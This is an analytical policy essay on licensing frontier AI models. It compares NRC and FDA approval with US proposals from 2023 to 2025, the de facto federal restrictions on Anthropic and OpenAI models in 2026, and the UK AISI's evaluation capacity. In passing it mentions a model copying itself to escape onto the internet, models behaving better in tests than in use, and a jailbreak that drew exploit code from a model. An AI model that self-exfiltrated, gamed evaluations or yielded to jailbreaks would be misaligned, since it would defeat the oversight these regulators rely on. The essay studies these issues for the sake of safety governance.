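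A president can legitimately bargain for cheaper drugs, but a drug's price is not evidence that it is safe and effective, which is the test Congress set. If the same officials negotiate the price and vote on the approval, patients cannot be sure that the price did not influence the vote. Kagan's caution about presidential involvement in individual cases applies more clearly here than to the NRC, where Trump's published orders concern reactors in general.

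### An elected president and the enacted standard

Presidential control makes licensing more democratic when it settles a general question in public, such as how long a review should take. Trump signed his deadlines, so voters who dislike them know whom to blame. Under the old arrangement, a voter angry about six-year reviews would have had to work out which commissioners were responsible, and could not have removed them.

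The argument is much weaker for a finding that a particular reactor is safe. Commissioners might approve the reactor because the evidence persuaded them or because they feared being fired, as Hanson was. They would sign the same document in either case, so voters could not see the pressure or hold the president responsible for it.

No single office can lawfully override the standard Congress enacted, though critics fear that one now can. *Slaughter* lets a president replace the commissioners, but their replacements must still find adequate protection, as the Yucca Mountain ruling implies. In practice, enforcing that requirement depends on someone suing. After *NRC v. Texas*, the challenger must already have become a party to the licensing case, and the judges will then defer to the agency's technical predictions. A president who appointed commissioners willing to accept more risk could therefore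 lower the level of protection without amending the Atomic Energy Act. So far, nobody has shown that this has happened with a reactor licence.

Congress is not deadlocked on nuclear power, though presidents often cite deadlock to defend acting alone. Legislators passed the ADVANCE Act almost unanimously, and the House passed two of the November bills with five votes against them in total. If Trump thinks adequate protection costs too much, he could ask Congress to define it. Congress could also require that at least one commissioner from outside the president's party agree before the NRC issues a licence. The Congressional Research Service lists supermajority voting among the options *Slaughter* appears to leave open, but warns that it could slow an agency down or stop it from acting.

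## The 2023 proposals to license frontier AI models

Companies need the NRC's permission to build a nuclear power plant in the United States. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed requiring a licence for powerful AI models. Senator Lindsey Graham then asked whether companies should need a licence for those too. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier and GPT-4, its most capable model, in March, and no federal law had required it to get approval first.

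According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. The agency would also set specific tests for models to pass before release, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would then audit the results.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, wanted a review like the FDA's before a company offered a product to a hundred million people. The developer would have to show that the benefits outweighed the harms, and the agency could recall the product later. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both men. She thought the government should regulate risky uses of AI, such as those in elections, mainly through existing agencies. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that this would work for general-purpose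 models, because the same tool can write a joke or help someone commit election fraud. But she could not picture a workable licensing scheme either.

Graham wanted an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress". The law firm Pillsbury lists Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the other senators who supported a new agency that day.

Altman was more cautious in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), where he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements". With registration alone, officials know that a model exists but have no power to stop its release. Later that month Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published a blueprint that went further, proposing licences for the most capable models and the data centres that train and run them.

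### Licences to release and licences to train

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published that July, made the most detailed early argument for licensing. Some of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The paper covered general-purpose models that could have dangerous capabilities, such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon, and considered two kinds of licence.

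A deployment licence would let a developer release a model widely once it had met a set of safety standards, much as the FDA lets a company sell a drug. If a model had both dangerous and safe uses, the licence might require the developer to check customers' identities or restrict what they could do with the model. A model whose severe risks nobody could reliably control should not be released.

A company would need a development licence before training a model. Anderljung and colleagues thought this might be necessary because someone could steal a model before its release, and because companies use models internally long before the public sees them. American law already has similar rules for other dangerous research. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and laboratories that hold certain deadly germs must register and accept inspections.

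"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" argued that licences were justified only for the riskiest AI work, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. It did not recommend licensing the models of 2023. It also warned that rushed rules could become outdated and hard to change.

### A model's path through the Blumenthal–Hawley framework

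On 7 September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework for an AI law. Blumenthal's office published it as an outline about a page long. Under it, a company with a new model would have gone through roughly these steps.

1. The company registers with an independent oversight body if it develops "sophisticated" general-purpose models, for which the senators gave GPT-4 as an example. Developers of models for "high-risk situations", such as facial recognition, must register too.
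2. To get a licence, it registers information about its models and maintains four programmes: risk management, testing before release, data governance and the reporting of harmful incidents.
3. The oversight body decides, and it can audit the company first. Conflict-of-interest rules apply to its staff.
4. The company tells users and business customers about the model's training data, accuracy, limits and safety, and gives independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it.
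5. If the model causes serious harm, the company reports it and the body records it in a public database. The body can take enforcement action, and injured people can sue. State attorneys general might also be able to enforce the law.

The second step requires a company to have a testing programme, but the senators did not require the model to pass the tests. On a literal reading, a company could discover that its model helped people make nerve gas and still qualify for a licence. The senators surely didn't intend that, but a statute would have needed a safety standard to prevent it.

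They also left other important choices open:

- **The body's form.** It could have been a commission or an agency with a single head. "Independent" would probably have meant protection from removal by the president, which the Supreme Court largely ended in 2026.
- **The trigger.** The senators gave one example each of "sophisticated" and "high-risk" but no definition.
- **The thing licensed.** The licence might have covered a company, a model or each new version of a model.
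- **Delay.** They set no deadline for a decision and did not rule out approval by default.
- **Challenges.** They didn't mention how the body could revoke a licence, or whether outsiders could oppose one.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that key elements of the framework needed to be defined before AI developers could be licensed. The framework was an outline, and the elements it left undefined would have determined whom the law restrained and how much.

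### Who gains from a licence

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that licensing would protect the market leaders. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who favour light regulation of technology, made a similar argument in June 2023 and warned that the industry could capture an AI licensing agency. Altman's support made the objection more plausible, since OpenAI could afford lawyers and safety teams that a newcomer could not.

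How much licensing favours established companies depends on where the threshold is. If a licence costs a company $5 million in testing and paperwork, it adds 5% to the cost of a model that takes $100 million to train, but doubles the cost of a $5 million model. Altman told senators that he wanted to spare start-ups, researchers and open-source developers by licensing only models above a threshold. That would exempt small models, but a well-funded newcomer competing with OpenAI at the top of the market would still face a review just as it was trying to catch up.

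Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can strengthen incumbents. They suggested subsidies for smaller developers, and a waiting period before regulators go to work for companies they have regulated. These precautions are sensible, but the agency would still depend heavily on the leading companies for information and trained staff.

Open models raise a different problem, because anyone can copy and change a model once its developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Marcus's plan to have the agency recall models would not work once weights had spread like this. That is a reason to review very dangerous open models more strictly before release. But a licence that required developers to monitor every user would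 effectively ban open models, including safe ones. A fairer law would let the agency approve open release when testing shows that even a modified copy is unlikely to cause severe harm.

### Does a licence restrict speech?

American courts are suspicious of any prior restraint, a rule that makes people get the government's permission before they speak. Whether this affects AI licensing depends on how far a model counts as speech.

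The closest precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s. Export law treated encryption software as a weapon, so he needed a licence to publish it online. He argued that the program expressed scientific ideas, and a federal district court agreed in 1996. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, also ruled for him, but its reasoning relied on the fact that programmers read source code. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the ruling is not binding precedent.

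Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, predict that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people create with it, but not its weights. They seem right about the weights, since people can't read billions of numbers as an argument or a story. Mark and Scher favour restricting dangerous AI and expect courts to accept a licensing system even if it restricts some speech, provided it has good procedural safeguards.

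Those safeguards could be demanding. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court let states license films only if the censor acted quickly, a court could promptly review the decision, and the censor had to prove that the film was legally unprotected. If a court applied this rule fully to AI, doubt would count against the agency instead of the applicant, which would reverse the main feature of licensing. The government would reply that it was testing whether a model could help attack a power grid, regardless of any opinions in the model's output. Courts have been more lenient with permits that have nothing to do with a speaker's message. An AI agency could therefore defend refusing a model much more easily because it could design a virus than because it produced disinformation, though Anderljung and colleagues listed both as dangerous capabilities.

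Mark and Scher see a greater constitutional obstacle to making AI research secret. Preventing scientists from publishing their findings would be a classic prior restraint, and the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger.

They also doubt that ordinary agency procedure can keep up with AI. Under the major questions doctrine, an existing agency would struggle to claim the power to license models without a new law from Congress. That law should state when a developer becomes entitled to release a model, because from then on the developer could demand a fair hearing before losing that right.

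### Why tests matter more than the veto

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who wrote the history of the FDA's reputation, and Carson Ezell examine the comparison between drugs and AI. They define "approval regulation" as a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Governments often adopt only one of these two parts. President Biden's October 2023 executive order, for instance, made developers of very large models report test results but gave officials no power to block a model.

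Testing and the power to refuse approval strengthen each other. A company tests more thoroughly when approval depends on the results, and the regulator can insist on a particular method because the company needs its permission. Drug companies also earn the most from new products, so even a profitable one has reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug. Most of the cost of this system comes from the experiments, but without reliable ones, officials would have little basis for using their veto.

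Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval work for drugs and compare them with AI.

| Condition | New drugs | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A stable product | The approved molecule stays the same | Users can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, which changes its risks |
| Known developers | A named company answers to the regulator for each drug | A few large companies for now; cheaper training could add many more |
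| Measurable harms | Researchers have decades of data on harms such as liver damage | Some feared harms have never happened, so nobody can reliably estimate their probability |
| Visible testing | Companies register human trials, and outside doctors and statisticians help run them | Companies decide what to record and share |
| Visible development | Doctors and insurers make it hard to sell a drug secretly | Large training runs need data centres that officials can watch; foreign or smaller projects may escape notice |

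They add that a drug that fails its trials usually sits harmlessly on a shelf, but someone can steal and use a model that its developer decided not to release. This gives an agency a reason to intervene during training, earlier than the FDA's decision on whether a drug can be sold.

Carpenter and Ezell regard testing as perhaps the most important problem. Drug trials produce rates, such as the share of patients whose livers fail, whereas AI developers rely heavily on red teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They compare red teaming with the stress tests banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined, and a model may also learn to behave better in tests than in use.

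A model can pass every test and still pose a large risk. Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts to get harmful help from a model and all fail. They can be 95% confident only that fewer than about three in 1,000 such attempts would succeed. If users made a million similar attempts, up to 3,000 could still succeed. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble what real users will try, which may well be false.

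Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving AI may not exist yet, but could develop. Training a frontier model is expensive and uses a lot of computing power, so officials may be able to find the few companies that do it. Better tests would do the most to make approval workable. The conditions for approving drugs also developed over time. The 1906 drug law let the government inspect and remove drugs already on the market, and Congress added review before sale decades later, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Reporting rules for AI could likewise help a future agency learn what to test.

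They admit that this gradual approach has a serious weakness, because society might not easily recover from the first catastrophe. Drug law improved after mass poisonings that officials could end by removing the drug from sale. A self-spreading computer attack might be much harder to stop. But a licence based on poor tests could make things worse by giving people false confidence, as the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX did. An agency that cannot yet measure a severe risk could still use its veto to limit a release to a small group of users while it learns more, without claiming to know that the model is safe.

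### Certification borrowed from aviation

Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, turns the general idea into a full procedure, based mainly on how the FAA certifies aircraft designs.

1. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of computing power asks the regulator for permission to train. It estimates what the model will be able to do at each stage and agrees to security measures.
2. While the regulator monitors training, the two sides write a list of requirements for release and plan an experiment to test each one.
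3. After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a document that states how the developer may release it and what safety measures must continue.

Requiring the model to pass tests fixes the most obvious gap in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. Agreeing on the experiments before anyone knows the results also makes it harder for a company to choose only the favourable ones. Monitoring during training could reveal an unexpected ability early.

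The plan still relies on the regulator knowing what to require. Salvador names this as a major challenge, along with designing reliable experiments, avoiding unnecessary costs and preventing companies from using unapproved models internally. A computing threshold may also miss a dangerous model trained efficiently. Altman thought a threshold based on capabilities would be more accurate but harder to write. A developer may not know a model's capabilities until it has trained the model, so a development licence probably has to use a computing threshold.

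Salvador is encouraged by how few people die on American airlines. But aircraft engineers can draw on a century of crashes and well-understood physics, and the FAA still missed the danger of MCAS. An AI regulator would start with much less knowledge, so it would need to be more willing than the FAA to reopen a certificate.

### The proposals of 2024 and 2025

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a narrower scheme. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if they were general-purpose or meant for sensitive fields such as bioengineering. A developer would need a licence before releasing a model, and officials would consider only whether its safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats were adequate. They could approve a low-risk model for open release and limit a riskier one to vetted customers. The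 senators suggested that a new agency, an existing department or a committee of several agencies could run the scheme. In December Romney and several colleagues introduced a related bill, which expired two weeks later, when that Congress ended and Romney retired.

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The Department of Energy would test models above the same computing threshold, and developers would have to take part and provide information on request. Developers that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill did not require a model to pass the tests before release, so it was not approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it. The department would instead use the results to recommend a permanent system to Congress.

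| Proposal | Trigger | When could the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models and high-risk uses | When the company lacks a licence; no safety standard for the model |
| *Certified Safe* (2024) | Computing power above a large threshold | When the model fails an agreed requirement; the regulator can also refuse permission to train |
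| Romney framework (2024) | More than 10²⁶ operations and certain kinds of model | When safeguards against four named threats are inadequate |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations | When the developer refuses to take part in testing |

The 2025 bill fits the idea of learning before licensing quite well. Its choice of the Energy Department as tester is less reassuring, because the department was also offering federal land for AI data centres. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest when it both helped and judged the Fermi reactor.

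None of these proposals became law, for several reasons. The 2023 framework remained an outline, and senators who wanted rules for AI had not agreed on whom to license or how. In May 2024 a bipartisan group led by Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, asked committees to work out when the government should require testing before release, but it did not endorse a licence. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order and made American leadership in AI the priority. Many legislators feared that a slow agency would help China catch up. Altman himself told a Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead.

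Voters also had no disaster like thalidomide to connect to the proposals. Supporters of AI licensing were asking Congress to impose an immediate burden to prevent harms that had mostly not happened. By June 2026, a bipartisan House draft relied on reporting and third-party audits, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues' *US Federal* (2026).

### What Congress would have handed over

Under the 2023 framework, Congress would have required developers of the most capable models to get a licence and run certain safety programmes. It would have left the oversight body to decide which models needed a licence, which harms justified refusing one and how much risk the public should accept. Those are the decisions that most need democratic backing. Even if the courts had upheld so broad a delegation, judges would have decided for themselves what "sophisticated" meant unless Congress had given that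 choice to the oversight body.

Marcus's proposal would have delegated even more. When the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its harms, both usually fall on the same patients. An AI model might help scientists find medicines while putting translators out of work and making fraud easier. An official who decided that the benefits outweighed the harms would be choosing between groups of citizens, and no test of the model could settle whose interests should count for more. Altman's agency would have had the narrower job of checking for specific dangerous abilities, though someone would still have had to decide how much of each ability to allow.

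The people at risk would have little chance to refuse, because they can decline to use a chatbot but cannot opt out of an epidemic that someone else uses it to start. Many of the victims could live abroad and have no vote in American elections. Anderljung and colleagues cite polls in which 52% and 70% of Americans supported some form of government approval for AI systems before release. The polls are evidence of support for licensing, but respondents had not agreed to any particular level of risk.

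The Romney framework would have kept more of the decision in Congress, because legislators would have chosen the four threats and the computing threshold. They could also have voted on how strong the evidence of safety must be for each threat. They could have made the law expire every two or three years, since a threshold might soon cover too many models or miss dangerous ones. As with drug user fees, regular renewal can give the industry a chance to shape the terms, so Congress would have needed to include independent scientists and public representatives in the negotiations from the start.

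## Federal control of AI model releases in 2026 without a licensing law

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were strong enough for a public release, so it let only a few organizations use the model. No federal law required this, because Congress had passed none of the licensing proposals of the previous three years. President Trump opposed licensing, but by the end of June his administration had forced two Anthropic models off the market and got OpenAI to hold back another model.

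### The order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on AI on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

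One was a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it, and help officials choose "trusted partners" to use it early. The government would have access for up to 30 days before those partners did, so the public might wait more than 30 days.

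The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security points out that Trump could not have created such a requirement by order without a statute to support it. The wording does not stop officials from using powers Congress has granted elsewhere, although a White House official later described the order as barring mandatory licensing. The order also gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, so a developer whose review dragged on for three months could not use it to sue.

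### An export rule that stopped a model at home

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. The public version, Fable 5, had safeguards that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

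Lutnick's legal argument had four steps.

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology that could threaten national security, including interim controls on emerging technologies.
2. Under the department's regulations, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can inform a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. One ground is an unacceptable risk that the product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. This kind of "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without notice and comment.
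3. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.
4. Letting a foreigner use an AI model over the internet counts as releasing it.

The fourth step is the weakest. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS had stated in three advisory opinions since 2009 that remote use of software is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology. Fable's users receive its answers but not its weights. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use. The bill would be less necessary if BIS already had that power.

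The government could reply that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a release. The government might also argue that particular answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. That argument is better, but it supports blocking only those answers, and Lutnick's letter restricted the whole model.

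The letter was also much broader than the rule it cited. That rule concerns military intelligence in certain countries, but the letter imposed the same licence requirement on civilians in Canada as on Chinese intelligence officers.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, still found the legal framework plausible on its face. His view is fair for model weights, because anyone who obtains them has the technology itself. But to control ordinary use of a chatbot, Lutnick relied on a power that Congress had not clearly granted, and the Supreme Court had rejected Trump's tariffs for a similar reason in February. A legal software company that used Fable and had employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which leaves a judge much less reason to decide whether they were lawful.

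### What officials knew about the danger

The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's safeguards, and used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He called the export controls a reluctant last resort. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" was to blame.

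Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tested could write the exploit code the jailbreak had produced, including several of its own weaker models and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to keep that ability from an attacker. But Anthropic chose the tests, and it was losing business every day the model was off. The jailbreak might also have worked for more dangerous requests that nobody had tried yet.

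Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he said the government had made its own assessment, and named the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the office that does such work. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Outsiders cannot check either claim against a published assessment.

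The administration's motives are also in doubt. Since February the Defense Department had been trying to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. On 22 June OpenAI updated a cybersecurity model with abilities close to those of Mythos, and Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found little political reaction. This doesn't prove that the government was punishing Anthropic, because officials may have had good reasons to treat the two companies differently. A written finding would have let others judge those reasons.

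On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after a 19-day absence. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised to work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments", according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. The FDA can also attach conditions to a drug's approval, but under powers that Congress has defined.

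### GPT-5.6 and the permission nobody admits giving

OpenAI planned to release its next family of models, GPT-5.6, to everyone. Two White House offices asked it to limit the release while the administration worked out how to test such models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

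On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected it might have to release the models in stages, but not that the government would have to approve each customer. OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", but it accepted the limits because it thought they were the fastest way to a wide release.

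Over the next two weeks CAISI tested the models further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent before the wide release, according to Fortune (2026). On 8 July Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and OpenAI released the models to the public the next day. A White House official denied that the administration had approved the release, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belong entirely to the companies.

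### Does this amount to licensing?

Critics who seldom agree about regulation think current federal control of AI releases amounts to licensing. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that wants stronger AI rules, argues that no developer could treat a government request as optional after the action against Anthropic. The libertarian Cato Institute opposes an FDA for AI, but it considers the current system "somehow worse than a formal licensing process" because the government can act without a public standard or an appeal.

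The administration's best reply is that OpenAI was legally free to release GPT-5.6 whenever it liked. Governments often ask companies for help with security, and a company may agree because it shares the concern. The arrangement was also quick, with 13 days between the limited and public releases, compared with about ten months for a standard FDA review.

But Kessler undermined the claim that the process is voluntary. When asked how the government could get the next developer to take part, he said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in Trump's order.

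In Anthropic's case, the government imposed a licence requirement that formally covered only foreigners. OpenAI's case is less clear, because nobody outside the talks knows what would have happened if the company had refused. "De facto licensing" fairly describes June and early July 2026. It is harder to say whether the term also fits the system that followed, because so little of that system is public.

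The White House's denial also weakens the democratic case for its actions. Kagan's argument for presidential control depends on voters being able to see that the president is in charge. The White House influenced who could use a product and when, then told the public that the company had decided everything.

### A framework only the companies can read

Officials finished the framework around the order's deadline and went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported that day that they did not plan to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

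Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". The framework leaves out open models, which is strange if the aim is to prevent harm, because Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours and no developer can do that with an open model. The administration has not publicly explained the choice. It may have thought that closed models were further ahead, or that reviewing open ones would hold back American developers.

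There are good security reasons to keep some of this secret. Publishing a working jailbreak would let attackers use it before the developer could fix it. If the exact tests were public, developers could train a model to pass them without making it safer, and foreign governments could learn which cyberattacks worry American officials most. Speed matters too, because a notice-and-comment rule can take a year or more, while a criminal can use a jailbreak in an afternoon.

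Those reasons apply to the test questions and the details of a flaw, but they don't explain why the public may not know which official decides, how long a review can last or how a company can challenge the result. The Next Web reports that the benchmarks and the threshold are classified but the framework is not. An official told the outlet that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a simpler measure of computing power or ability, so a developer can tell whether its model is likely to need a review.

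### What a statute would have supplied

On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the action against Anthropic (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had judged other models by the same standard, what would persuade it to lift the restriction, and who would decide. When the FDA rejects a drug, the company can already answer most of these questions about the decision.

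| What the applicant needs | A drug company under the drug law | Anthropic in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A standard | "Safe" and supported by "substantial evidence" that the drug works | An "unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence, with no published test of when a model poses one |
| Reasons | A letter listing what is wrong with the application | No details of the danger in the letter, then verbal evidence |
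| A deadline | 180 days by statute, with shorter or longer targets under the fee agreements | "Until further notice" |
| An appeal | A hearing, then a federal appeals court | Private talks with the officials who had imposed the restriction |

Written reasons would have mattered most. If Lutnick had written down why Fable was more dangerous than its competitors, Anthropic could have answered him point by point, and other developers would have known what to fix in their own models. The drug law lets the FDA keep trade secrets out of its published documents, so an agency can give reasons without revealing everything.

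A standard would also protect people who have no connection to the company. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly letting one political party use a powerful new model before an election while denying it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened. But under the executive order, officials help choose who gets early access, and the order does not require them to publish the list or treat rivals equally.

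A statute that lets officials stop any "unreasonably dangerous" model could leave them almost as free as they are now. The FDA's priority vouchers show that political bargaining can also enter a system that has a statute, deadlines and courts. Still, a drug company that suspects favouritism can challenge the decision in court by citing the test the FDA was supposed to apply.

Kessler's letter procedure also lacked a check inside the government. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally help review export licence applications, but Kessler said an "is informed" letter doesn't need their formal agreement. Commerce could therefore require a licence for Fable more easily than it could grant one. That makes sense for an emergency lasting a few days, but much less sense for a restriction with no end date.

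### Who should be able to stop a model

Most of the critics accept that the government will sometimes need to stop a release. On the day it switched off its models, Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe ones through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before Lutnick's letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government act when an outside assessment finds unacceptable risks.

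The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but it wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. The Cato Institute also wants Congress to pass a law, but one that covers only significant risks and sets firm limits on the regulator. They disagree about how much regulation AI needs, but both proposals would have required Lutnick to justify his actions to someone outside the administration.

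Anthropic's draft legislation would require a court order, which would reverse the usual burden in licensing by making the government persuade a judge that a model is dangerous. This would suit Anthropic, which sells models, but it would also protect the public from an official with a grudge. It need not be slow, because judges often rule on search warrants within hours. The harder problem is that a judge who has an hour and a classified file will probably believe the government's experts. Judge Bazelon raised a similar problem about leaded petrol.

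One way to combine these ideas is to let officials stop a model immediately for two weeks, then require them to prove their case to a judge. The hearing would be private where necessary, and an independent expert would advise the court. In June, the two weeks would have ended on the day OpenAI began its restricted release, five days before Fable came back. Officials would still have had time to examine the Amazon report, and Anthropic would have known when it could answer them.

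Some of the bills in Congress deal with other parts of the problem. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority over foreigners who use American technology over the internet. If Congress passed it without adding a standard or an appeal process for AI models, it would fix the weakest part of Lutnick's legal argument without changing his procedure. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require openness, independent audits and security testing, according to Tech Policy Press. Those duties would give officials better evidence, but to stop a model they would also need the power to refuse its release. The Center for American Progress calls two other bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts to address the problem.

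The administration added another voluntary arrangement on 29 September, when Trump and executives from six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on what he calls "super intelligence". The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor may well find a danger that a company's own staff have missed, but the company could ignore the finding without breaking the law because the accord is not legally enforceable.

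Congress has little time left to replace these promises with a statute. Any bill it has not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

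## Whether a government agency can evaluate frontier AI models

A licensing law for AI would achieve little if the officials applying it could not tell a dangerous model from a safe one. They would need to find out whether a model can, for example, break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon, and how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards that block such requests. They would also need to check the developer's safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe to use in a particular way.

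The simplest safety case is that the model isn't capable of anything very dangerous. In November 2024 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a template for making that argument about hacking. Once a model can hack well, its developer has to argue instead that safeguards will stop people from using it to hack. That is much harder to check, because it depends on what people might do to get around the safeguards.

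AISI provides the best available evidence on whether a government agency can evaluate frontier AI models. It has tested leading models for almost three years and publishes many of its results, though it has no power to stop a release.

### Staff, money and access

When Ian Hogarth arrived to lead the British effort in June 2023, the technology department had one AI researcher. Less than a year later, the institute had more than 30, including research directors from Google DeepMind and Oxford University (AISI, 2024). It now has about 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Xander Davies, who leads its attacks on models' safeguards, took the job instead of one in San Francisco.

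Pay makes recruitment difficult, though evidently not impossible. AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, and a senior researcher can earn several times that at a leading AI company. Special pay scales could help, and a 2016 US law already lets the FDA pay scientists it struggles to hire as much as the president earns. Secondments could also help. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that the British and American institutes agreed in 2025 to exchange staff. Engineers on loan from AI companies would know the models best, but they would soon return to employers whose products they had evaluated.

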